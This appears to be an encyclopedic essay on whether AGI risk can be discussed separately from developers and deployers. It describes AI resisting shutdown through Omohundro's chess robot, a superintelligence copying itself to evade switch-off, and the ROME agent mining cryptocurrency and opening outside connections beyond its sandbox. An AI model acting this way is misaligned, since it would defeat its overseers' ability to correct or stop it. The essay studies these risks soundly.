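# Should artificial general intelligence be discussed separately from the people who would deploy it?

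## What does it mean to discuss AGI apart from the people who deploy it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers and companies define it differently and disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. For more than a decade they have also disagreed about how to discuss its dangers, especially whether it makes sense to ask what such a system might do without also asking who built it, who released it and who set it running.

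Some critics think AGI cannot be discussed apart from the people who deploy it. They argue that a program has effects only once people install it on machines, connect it to something like a stock exchange or a weapon, keep those machines working and treat the output as meaningful. Future systems, however capable, will result from a long series of human decisions about what to fund, build, test and release. Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety* (2017), therefore directed public worry at the people who make those decisions, with the motto "follow the humans". They still accepted that people may adopt badly bounded AI and that it can then escape human control.

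Others reply that a sufficiently capable system creates dangers that no study of its operators would reveal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning. It is hard to specify exactly what a machine should do, so a powerful system may end up pursuing something else. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gather resources, since it can achieve nothing once it no longer exists. If people then try to correct it, a system far more capable than they are might stop them. This could happen even if those people were careful and well-meaning, so replacing them with other careful people would not help much. Those who hold this view accept that people build these systems, but think the builders' intentions are a poor guide to what the systems will do.

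The dispute took shape in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published two open letters. One asked AI researchers to aim to benefit society as well as increase AI's capability, and the other opposed autonomous weapons. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) thought the weapons letter made much more sense than fears of an uncontrollable future AI, because they read its warning about weapons falling into the wrong hands as a warning about people. The quarrel became public in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely, and technology executives, academics and politicians signed a statement on existential risk from the Center for AI Safety. According to Swoboda and colleagues, an editorial in *Nature* and the AI researcher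 Timnit Gebru objected that such warnings drew attention away from harm already occurring. By then the critics were complaining about political influence as well as bad descriptions of technology.

### The terms

The definition of AGI matters here because some definitions depend on human institutions more than others do. OpenAI's 2018 definition concerns systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that this reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. Under this definition, an unchanged machine could also start or cease to qualify as AGI because wages and customers' tastes had changed. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.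 That definition uses people only as a standard of comparison. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), explains that breadth and level of ability also cause confusion. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but already counted as AGI under some older definitions, several years ago, because they were general.

In September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. The model reached 99.9% on one of ARC Prize's tests under one setup, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Two months later, the head of Google DeepMind still called developing AGI his company's guiding ambition, according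 to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. In late 2026, then, AGI is partly a hypothesis and partly a disputed label for systems already in use.

A **capability** is what a system can do when directed to do it, no matter who directs it. It depends almost entirely on the machine, but also on the software around the model. ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the moves. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra through it twice at the same reasoning setting. With simple software that let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored 62.7%. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, it scored 98.6%. A claim about capability is therefore about a model together with software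 that somebody chose. But the claim doesn't cover that person's purposes, so people can discuss capabilities somewhat separately from deployers.

The **developer** is the organisation that trains a model. The **deployer** is the person or organisation that puts the system to use, and the **operator** gives the running system its task or supervises it. If a hospital buys access to a language model for its doctors to draft discharge letters, the company that trained the model is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor using the model is the operator. The model, the doctors, the records office and the hospital's rules for checking letters form a **sociotechnical system**, which is a technology combined with the people and institutions that make it work.

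An **AI agent** is an AI model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and chooses its own steps towards the goal. Agents reduce the operator's role. The doctor reads every letter, but someone who gives an agent an afternoon's work may not see any of it until the evening.

One organisation can hold all of these roles. When a company tests an unreleased model, or trains it on practice tasks, the developer is also the deployer. OpenAI was both in the summer of 2026, when agents running on its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In such a case there is no customer, and leaving the deployer out of the discussion also leaves out the developer.

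These debates keep returning to three kinds of danger. **Misuse** is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2022 that a system for designing medicines could be repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The researchers did this as a warning, but doing it to poison people would be misuse. **Misalignment** is a system's pursuit of ends or means that its developers and operators did not intend. The usual illustration is King Midas, who could no longer eat after he was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. **Loss of control** occurs when the people responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop it, for instance because an agent has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the International AI Safety Report 2026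 connects this danger with the abilities to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown.

Misalignment and loss of control can occur together or separately. A misaligned system with a working off switch causes trouble, but its operators still control it. A person could also cause a loss of control on purpose by releasing an agent with instructions to spread.

### Three questions in the word "separately"

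Someone who asks whether AGI should be discussed separately from its deployers may be asking whether a risk can be explained without describing the deployer, whether anything other than people bears responsibility for the harm, or whether capabilities should have their own rules regardless of the deployer's intentions.

Suppose a dog bites a visitor. A vet might explain that the dog had a sore ear and the visitor's hand came too close to it, without mentioning the owner. But hardly anyone would blame the dog. If anyone is to blame, it is the owner, who knew about the dog's temper and left the gate open. We can therefore leave the owner out when explaining the bite, but not when assigning blame. The town council may also require a muzzle on every dog above a certain size, whether or not its owner is gentle, because of what a large dog's jaws can do. That rule is based on the dog's size, although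 the owner has to buy the muzzle.

The answers can change with the case. If the owner had trained the dog to attack strangers, an explanation based on its sore ears would miss nearly everything. A rough test of how far the deployer belongs in an explanation is to imagine someone else in charge of the same system. If the harm would disappear under any decent and competent deployer, the explanation has to include the actual one. If it would persist under all of them, most of the explanation lies in the system.

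Misuse of the medicine-designing program depends on both the poisoner's intent and the program's capabilities, so an explanation that left out either would be incomplete. By contrast, a mistake of the Midas kind can persist when the deployer changes, because it does not depend on anyone's bad intentions.

This test has a gap because it varies the deployer but not the developer. Nobody designed the dog's sore ear, whereas a company chose how to train the model and when to stop. We can often explain what a system did on a given day by the tendencies it had that day, much as the vet explains the bite without mentioning the breeder. But to explain why the system had those tendencies, we have to go back to its training. Johnson and Verdicchio insist that the origin of a machine's goal always leads back to a human designer's choice. Someone can accept this and still hold that the choice did not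 let the designer foresee the result, which is roughly where the two sides disagree.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, and people often confuse them when arguing about AI. **Causal responsibility** means having helped cause something. A dog that bites someone has it, and so does the broken latch that let the dog out. **Moral responsibility** means deserving blame or praise, which people usually reserve for those who can understand a reason and act on it. **Legal responsibility** is whatever the law assigns, including **liability**, a duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. A legislature can make the dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner took every sensible precaution, and it can place the same kind of duty on a company. So "people" in the question about responsibility has to include the organisations through which people act.

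Johnson and Verdicchio write that the people who release a dangerous robot will be responsible for the consequences, and that the artefact will not. They must mean that the people, and not the robot, will have to answer for the consequences. They cannot mean causal responsibility, because a robot that knocks someone over has helped to cause the fall.

A machine may sometimes cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. This is called a **responsibility gap**, an idea the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. In one of his examples, which Johnson and Verdicchio discuss and reject, a dog-shaped toy robot learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Even if Matthias is right that no one is morally to blame, a court could still order the manufacturer to pay if the law imposed liability without fault.

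Blame for past harm also differs from a duty to prevent future harm. A family that adopts a dog from a shelter is not to blame for the people it bit last year, but from then on the family must keep it from biting anyone else. The former owner may deserve all the blame for the earlier bites and be unable to prevent another. The two 2017 articles contain both ideas. In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio refer to people responsible for ensuring that AI does not get out of control, which is a duty about the future. Their remark about those who release a dangerous robot concerns who will answer for harm after it has happened.

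Someone who fears loss of control can readily accept the duty, because warnings about AGI are addressed to people. The 2015 letter on research priorities, for example, asked researchers to change what they worked on. It is harder to say whether someone is to blame for every failure, because that depends on what they knew and could have done.

Rules are a separate question, because even a rule about a capability binds whoever builds or holds the machine. A government might require developers to test before release whether a model can help make chemical weapons, regardless of what buyers intend. Or it might leave the model unregulated and punish those who make the weapons. The case for testing every model is strongest where one bad deployer among thousands could do great damage, or where harm could occur on the developer's premises before there are any buyers. Rules about use look more sensible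 for abilities that most people would use harmlessly, such as writing a persuasive letter.

Someone can consistently believe that only people are ever responsible and still want rules for capabilities. People who think the worst risks lie in the systems themselves can also consistently oppose such rules, arguing that nobody can yet measure capabilities well enough to write them into law. The ARC Prize figures somewhat support that objection. A regulator who set the limit at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have allowed GPT-6 Astra with one set of software around it and blocked it with the other.

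## Does talk of autonomous AI hide the people who make it?

The critics' case draws most on *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), by Johnson and Verdicchio. They object that researchers call machines "autonomous", which the public takes to mean something like free will. They also object that researchers describe future AI as if it would arrive by itself, without the programmers, investors and managers whose decisions would have produced it, a habit they call **sociotechnical blindness**. They think this habit makes people afraid of the wrong thing and may impede AI research, so the article defends the field as well as criticising it.

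### The artefact and the system

They first distinguish two meanings of "AI". A **computational artefact** is a device that works by computation, such as a computer program, a thermostat, which also senses temperature, or a robot, which also moves. An **AI system** is the whole sociotechnical system, including people and institutions. A military drone may select a target and fire by itself, but somebody decided to launch it, and the strike is an act of war because governments regard it as one. A program for a new currency only moves numbers around until people accept those numbers as money.

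The distinction is sound, but it tells us more about some machines than others. In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio compare stories of AI without people to a stock exchange where bots keep trading after everyone has lost interest in making money. They are right that this would hardly be a stock exchange any more, because money stops being money when nobody believes in it. But a drone's missile would kill the same people whether or not any government regarded the strike as war. People have to build an artefact and keep it supplied with power, but it can sometimes hurt them even if they find no meaning in what it does.

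### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Johnson and Verdicchio call an artefact autonomous to the extent that it settles its course of action at run time, from the conditions around it and without human input. This definition is narrower than running without help, which many machines do. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. In a program that buys shares in the best company on the market, the programmer defines "best", but the purchase depends on data that arrive while the program is running. If two companies tie, a version that picks one itself, perhaps with a random number, is more autonomous than a version that asks its owner to choose. Sensors and motors add to an artefact's autonomy. A garden-watering robot that measures soil moisture needs its owner less than a timer does, because nobody has to switch it off after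 rain.

Human autonomy is the capacity to decide, choose and act, and is tied to ideas about freedom. Philosophers have traditionally thought that it makes people moral beings, who can be expected to follow rules. Johnson and Verdicchio believe that when engineers use "autonomy" in the computational sense, non-experts understand it in the human sense, and so imagine a machine with interests of its own.

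Experts who worry about AI don't necessarily make that mistake. Johnson and Verdicchio criticise the researcher Steve Omohundro at greatest length. His slides *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) define autonomous systems as taking actions to achieve goals "in ways not pre-planned by their designers". Johnson and Verdicchio describe AI research in nearly the same way, as the design of artefacts that can reach a goal although no programmer has fully specified the route. Neither description requires the system to have a will.

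The word "agent" now causes similar trouble. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe an "agentic" system as a loop in which a program gets text from a language model, reads it, calls whatever tool the text specifies, stores the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. They note that Google describes its AI agents as showing reasoning, planning and memory and having some autonomy to make decisions. A company can benefit from the appeal of this richer meaning and, when challenged, say it meant only the loop. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and think it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

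It is hard to know how much effect the wording has by itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, also recommends more careful language, but it acknowledges that few of the studies it covers directly changed the description to test its effect.

### Unpredictable, but within limits

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that when a machine is unpredictable, it is usually because people lack some information about it. The owner of the garden robot can't say which garden it is in because she hasn't been watching. Even the programmer who wrote a random number generator can't predict its output without knowing the exact millisecond it started. Some devices take their random numbers from photons, and nobody can predict those. But the designer still decided what the numbers could affect, such as which of two equally good companies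 the share-buying program picks.

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that even when a machine's next action is unpredictable, the range of things it can do has firm limits. Nobody knows which way a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will turn next, but everyone knows that it won't fly, because it has no parts to fly with. If its program contains no operation for computing the square root of 2, it will never compute it. They say the same of machines that learn, and mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, which picked up racial slurs from users and began tweeting them. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and confirmed that Tay was offline. The tweets were a surprise, but Johnson and Verdicchio find it reassuring that Tay did not learn new kinds of action, such as accessing internet banking services.

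### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Roboticists often tell nervous visitors that they can always unplug a robot. But an unplugged robot wins no games, so this one would adopt the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would adopt the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently. It would also have reason to break into computers and rob banks, because computing power and money for chess books would help it win.

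The reasoning assumes a machine that scores possible outcomes, has a model of the world and takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot will win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't. There is a 90% chance that the roboticist will unplug it, so if it does nothing, it can expect 100 wins. If it can cut that chance to 10% by knocking her hand away, it can expect 900. It therefore knocks her hand away, although fear of death plays no part in the calculation. If the designers had also made it subtract 10,000 from its score for injuring a person, and the blow was sure to injure her, the robot would have left her alone.

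Johnson and Verdicchio reply that self-protection belongs to living things, and that in a robot it could only be computation resulting from human instructions. They also argue that to kill someone, a chess robot would need sensors that could find a body and an arm that could use a weapon, and that somebody would have had to install them. In *AI Anxiety*, they ask "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" Finally, they insist that no machine can act unless its software contains the relevant command, and they call the alternative magic.

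The complaint about metaphor is partly fair. Omohundro compares his robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess and even gives the proportion of prisoners who are sociopaths. But he defines a "drive" as a subgoal that is useful for many goals, and his arithmetic doesn't depend on the comparison.

The point about commands seems weaker to me than it first looks, because software can contain a command that nobody wrote.

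Navigation software uses a map and a destination to work out, during the trip, that a driver should turn left at a particular church. Nobody at the company writes that instruction. Johnson and Verdicchio's own definition of autonomy allows for this, since it concerns actions that a machine settles at run time. They also accept that an instruction may reach a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning", in which case it may be one that no programmer has ever seen.

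Their best objection is the question about equipment. An ordinary chess program has no information about its plug and can output only moves. Omohundro doesn't explain how his robot knows about roboticists and banks, and the story only works if somebody took a much more general machine and set it to play chess. But asking about the knife is a weaker objection to a machine like that, because an arm that can lift a bishop can also push a hand away, and an internet connection that fetches old chess games can also reach banks.

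The charge of sociotechnical blindness does not quite fit Omohundro either. The only person in his chess story is the roboticist reaching for the plug, but the paper it comes from discusses many others. In the abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) blames military and economic pressures for the rapid development of autonomous systems and predicts harm unless designers take great care. Omohundro (2008) had attached the same condition to an earlier version of the robot. He wants builders to give their systems cooperative goals and societies to create laws and enforcement to restrain them. Someone who heard only the story would miss all this, which is roughly what Johnson and Verdicchio fear will happen to the public.

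### The argument in steps

Johnson and Verdicchio don't number their premises, but their argument comes to something like this:

1. A computational artefact can do only what its program and hardware allow.
2. People choose the hardware, and they either write the program or set up the training that produces it.
3. So the artefact's behaviour stays within limits that its designers specified.
4. So fear of uncontrollable machines is misdirected.
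5. Putting a machine that can harm people into the world is a human act.
6. People answer for their acts, and machines cannot answer for anything.
7. So if the machine does harm, the people who released it answer for the harm.

Line 3 is an empirical claim, and a single machine that broke its designers' limits would count against it. Lines 5 and 6 are normative claims about who is accountable. The reassurance in line 4 depends on line 3, but the conclusion about responsibility in line 7 does not. Johnson and Verdicchio present the reassurance and the conclusion together, so a reader could easily conclude that people are responsible for machines because machines stay within the limits people gave them.

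Few people would dispute line 1. The first problem is in line 3, because the limits a program sets are not always the ones its designers specified. They are the same for the prime number printer, but a language model consists largely of numbers that training adjusted and nobody wrote, and its developers discover much of what it can do by trying it.

### Agents that write their own code

Tay could only tweet, but many AI agents can now write and run programs, so the comparison with a Roomba doesn't fit them. A designer doesn't have to include an operation for the square root of 2, because the agent can write one in a line. If the agent can write software that communicates over the internet, no one has to add a separate ability to use a banking website. The agent is still limited by its skill, computing power, network access and passwords, and people control most of those. But these limits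 allow far more than a list of permitted actions would, and they only work if people set them correctly.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, a program only prints the model's text, and a human controls everything else. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which tool to use, and then whether to take another step. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control. They write that many modern agents are designed to take "previously undefined actions", which is hard to reconcile with line 3.

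*Let It Flow* (2025) reports an incident during the development of ROME, a coding agent. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) links the development team to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Early one morning, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but when they compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs, they found that ROME had run the code responsible. It had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one. Unlike Tay, which said offensive things in the medium it was built for,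 ROME went outside the kind of work its developers had given it.

This account comes from the developers themselves, who call the behaviour a side effect of training. As a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, they give no specific reason why the agent mined. Johnson and Verdicchio could also reply, correctly, that ROME never exceeded its hardware or created a network connection from nothing, but this supports only line 1. The developers intended the agent to stay inside a sandbox, an environment that closes a program off from other computers, and by their account its actions went beyond it.

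The reporting on ROME still supports Johnson and Verdicchio's point about language. Axios's headline describes the agent as freeing itself, and heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* describes it as developing "a mind of its own". Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* is more careful, denying that the agent made a conscious decision and pointing to the training method. A journalist can therefore use the wrong sense of autonomy while reporting a real failure of the limits the designers set.

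LaCroix and colleagues still call present systems "designer-specified computational processes". That description fits the loop, which designers specified, better than it fits the steps an agent takes inside it. Sasha Luccioni co-wrote both that article and the one by Mitchell and colleagues. The two articles are compatible if designers can specify a process without specifying the actions it leads to.

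### Who answers when the limits fail

Even if line 3 is false for some agents, line 7 can still be true. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day can't predict which hedge will catch fire, but nobody holds the fire responsible for the damage. Her neighbours would probably blame her more for lighting a fire she knew she couldn't control. Lines 5 and 6 don't require her to have predicted the fire's path, or a developer to have predicted an agent's actions.

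Microsoft's response to Tay fits this. Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that better testing or closer observation might have prevented the slurs. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company had carried out stress tests and user studies but overlooked the weakness that users exploited. It took "full responsibility" for failing to see the possibility, while warning that it could not predict every misuse. A corporate apology proves nothing about ethics, but a company can accept responsibility for a machine it could not fully predict without contradicting itself.

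Blame depends on what people knew. Johnson and Verdicchio think the chess robot's designer would be irresponsible if he or she realised that it would play on even when that meant someone's death. The case is harder if the designer could not have known, and some philosophers see a responsibility gap there. But each published account of an agent doing something nobody requested makes it harder for developers to claim ignorance. A developer who read about ROME and then gave a similar agent open network access could hardly claim to be surprised by what it did.

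Line 5 also needs some repair. Nobody had released ROME when it began mining, so the human act was to run its training on servers that could reach the internet. The word "people" is also too vague to help much in finding the right person. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from earlier technological disasters, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. The nurse who now has to check the chatbot is blamed instead of its provider. An investigator looking for the people involved could wrongly stop at the nurse.

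### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter about AI, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's text appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, answered the letter within days. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of AI come from the acts of the people and corporations deploying it, and that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because such language makes people credit software with agency. They wanted the law to make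 companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to hold builders accountable for their products' outputs. Their position is very close to line 7 and does not rely on line 3, since a company can be accountable for outputs it failed to predict.

The statement's charge that the letter hid the builders is only partly convincing. The phrase about digital minds does draw attention away from companies. But the letter addressed its main demand to those companies, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Asking laboratories to stop training a machine assumes that it will not appear without them. Gebru and her co-authors are more convincing about other people the letter neglected, such as workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models, artists whose work companies had taken and migrants facing automated border controls.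 They thought these people should have a say in what gets built.

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", later directly addressed the possibility of losing control of AI. In a 2025 article, she and her colleagues doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, because nobody has shown that agents have beliefs or desires in the sense philosophers usually intend. Mitchell and her colleagues still warn that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control, and they ask developers not to build one.

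## If human failings lie behind every AI risk, need we study AGI at all?

If a developer ignores that advice, builds such an agent and loses control of it, the mistake will be human. Some critics conclude that if human failings lie behind every danger from AI, people can deal with the danger by dealing with those failings, and have little need to study machines that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues call this the **Argument from Human Frailty**. They assembled it from interviews, opinion pieces and press statements, so perhaps no single critic would accept every step.

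Some AI researchers hold similar views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One respondent answered that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another said people wrongly expect the danger to come from a rogue AI, when it could come from slow harms to society such as growing inequality.

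### The premises

Swoboda and colleagues use "frailties" to mean the ordinary limits of human beings, such as slow reactions, forgetfulness, bias and selfishness. Organisations have them too. Suppose again that a hospital uses a language model to draft its discharge letters. The developer shows frailty in design if it trains the model on badly kept records. A doctor who has seen a hundred good letters and signs the next one unread shows frailty in use. Officials show frailty in regulation if they write the safety rules to suit the companies that lobbied them.

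In the argument, existential risk means the risk of human extinction, and a **superintelligence** is a system that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. It goes like this:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty is present.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
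4. They have reason to reduce those frailties anyway, whether or not AI threatens human existence.
5. If lines 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

Few people would dispute line 4, since careless doctors and badly designed software already hurt people. Swoboda and colleagues object to lines 1 and 5.

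### Oxygen and fire

Line 2 also needs checking, because a necessary condition may be a bad place to intervene. An ordinary house fire needs oxygen, so removing all the oxygen from houses would prevent every house fire, but it would also kill the residents. Fire safety therefore concentrates on wiring, flammable furniture and smoke alarms, even though many fires start without faulty wiring. Sometimes oxygen is the right target, as when a cook puts a lid on a burning pan. Whether to target a necessary condition depends on how completely we can remove it and how much difficulty or harm that would involve, and we can't learn either from the fact that it is necessary.

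Removing only part of a necessary condition may achieve very little. A fire needs oxygen, but it goes on burning in slightly thinner air. Similarly, if human frailty is necessary for an AI disaster, a world of flawless people would be safe, but a world of somewhat more careful people might not be much safer than ours.

Line 2 also refers to "relevant" frailties, and somebody has to find out which those are. For example, shops once X-rayed customers' feet to see whether their shoes fitted. People could learn that this was careless only by studying what X-rays do to the body, not by studying the shop assistants. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue against line 5 that people may have to study scenarios of AI takeover before they can prevent the human failings that matter most.

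A defender can reply that money and attention are limited. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that society spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because strikes are unlikely. Their point is part of a wider complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But even Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue. Their asteroid comparison also counts against line 5, since astronomers had to study asteroids to learn that strikes are rare. Swoboda and colleagues add that anyone who thinks we lack the resources to work on both existential risk and present harms has to show that we do.

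### Harm without a careless person

Line 1 is the claim that AI can threaten human existence only through human frailty. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a possible exception, in which researchers in different places might each do sensible, careful work and still produce something dangerous when their results are combined.

A smaller version of this has already happened. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell call this kind of case "diffusion of responsibility" because no single group is primarily accountable for the technology. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already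 given uncoordinated development its own category.

Critch and Russell also describe a future in which companies buy software that helps managers, then let it do more and more of the managing because firms that keep people in charge can't match their rivals' prices. For a while almost everyone is better off. Then the automated companies start trading mainly with each other, and they use up farmland and drinking water that people need. By the time board members are sure something is wrong, everyone depends on these companies and nobody can stop them. The story is fiction and can't show that such an outcome is likely, but it describes a disaster that is hard to blame on any one reckless person.

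The defender's best reply is that this is frailty too. People who combine results without checking what they do together are careless as a group, and a regulator who lets untested trading programs interact has failed at their job. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the reply has merit, and their own definition of frailty includes the failings of groups.

### The triviality objection

The reply makes Line 1 too broad to be useful. If the defender can always find a human failing by tracing decisions back far enough, then human frailty lies behind every harm that any technology has ever done. Line 1 becomes true of bridges, aspirin and toasters, and it gives no guidance about what to do differently with AI. Swoboda and colleagues call it "trivially true" in that case. Critch and Russell give an example of the same fault in their own field. Sorting all AI disasters by whether they happened on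 a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case without helping to deal with any of them.

To escape the objection, a defender has to name particular failings. "Laboratories train agents on servers with internet access and don't watch the traffic" is useful advice, unlike "People are careless", and it is specific enough that it could be false of a given accident. But it is also partly about the machine. Few people would have put unwatched traffic high on a list of human failings before somebody saw an agent such as ROME open a connection to an outside computer during training. So making line 1 more informative makes line 5 harder to believe.

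Tracing a harm back to people is still useful, because a court or an inquiry has to do it to decide who should answer for the harm. But it is a poor way to decide what to research.

### If there is only one chance

The best evidence that people can overcome their failings is the fall in accidental deaths that the psychologist Steven Pinker describes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He reports that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. People presumably didn't become that much less forgetful, but governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed the rules and the machines. Pinker finds it absurd to imagine people "so gifted" that they can design an all-powerful AI, "yet so idiotic" that they would give it control of the universe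 without testing it.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that AI may differ from other technologies because, if a superintelligence does threaten human existence, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. The safety record Pinker describes depended on people surviving accidents and studying them.

An invented example shows why a 95% improvement might be too small. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a 1% chance every year of making a fatal mistake with a superintelligence, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them makes it within ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Now suppose better habits bring the same improvement that transformed road safety, cutting each laboratory's yearly risk by 95%, to 0.05%. The chance of extinction within ten years would still be 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they could be far lower.

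A defender can answer that smaller accidents will come first and people will learn from them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take this possibility seriously and mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships. They think an AI accident would work as a warning only if it was fairly large, an AI system had clearly caused it, and no small adjustment to the system would have prevented it. They also expect people to be tempted to blame any accident on human error. The Argument from Human Frailty encourages this. An investigator who stops after finding the employee with the wrong network settings has identified a real failing, but hasn't explained why the agent looked for a way out.

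Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can reduce their frailties far enough. They point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, assess the risk so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, it is hard to be confident that humanity will recognise the danger and manage it. The defender can fairly reply that the people who would study AGI have the same frailties, and that studying it doesn't cure them. But that is a reason to be modest about both kinds of work, not to drop either.

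### Checkpoints

Other sceptics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with ours, but they think people will still have several opportunities to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the **Checkpoints for Intervention Argument**. Before a disaster could happen, people would have to decide to build such a machine, and later give up control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and give it access to weapons of mass destruction. They could intervene at any of these checkpoints, and if the machine still threatened them, they could switch it off.

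Pinker's version is the shortest. He grants that one can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and advises against building one. Richards and colleagues argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep humanity alive, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, chip-making and much else ran without human workers, and people could reconsider at each major step towards that. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he worried mainly about malicious use.

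A critic who uses both arguments has to believe that people are careless enough to cause every AI disaster and careful enough to stop it in time. Both can be true, because one firm's blunder may alert another firm or a government, but that depends on how the failures are connected. Suppose, as another invented example, that people fail at each of the five checkpoints half the time. If the failures are independent, all five occur only about 3% of the time. If one cause, such as fierce competition between companies, makes people fail at all the checkpoints or at none, the figure is 50%. Cappelen and colleagues similarly say that their own layers of safety protect humanity well only if the holes in them don't line up.

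### After a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence, which is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion. They expect it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people with faked messages, and break into military networks without anyone's permission. Before anyone tried to turn it off, it could have copied itself to other computers or become so embedded in power grids that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

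Much of this follows from the definition, so anyone who doubts that a machine could be so good at everything will doubt the rest too. But the checkpoints can also fail without a superintelligence. In Critch and Russell's story, thousands of ordinary business decisions lead to a fully automated economy, and no single decision seems to call for reconsidering humanity's future.

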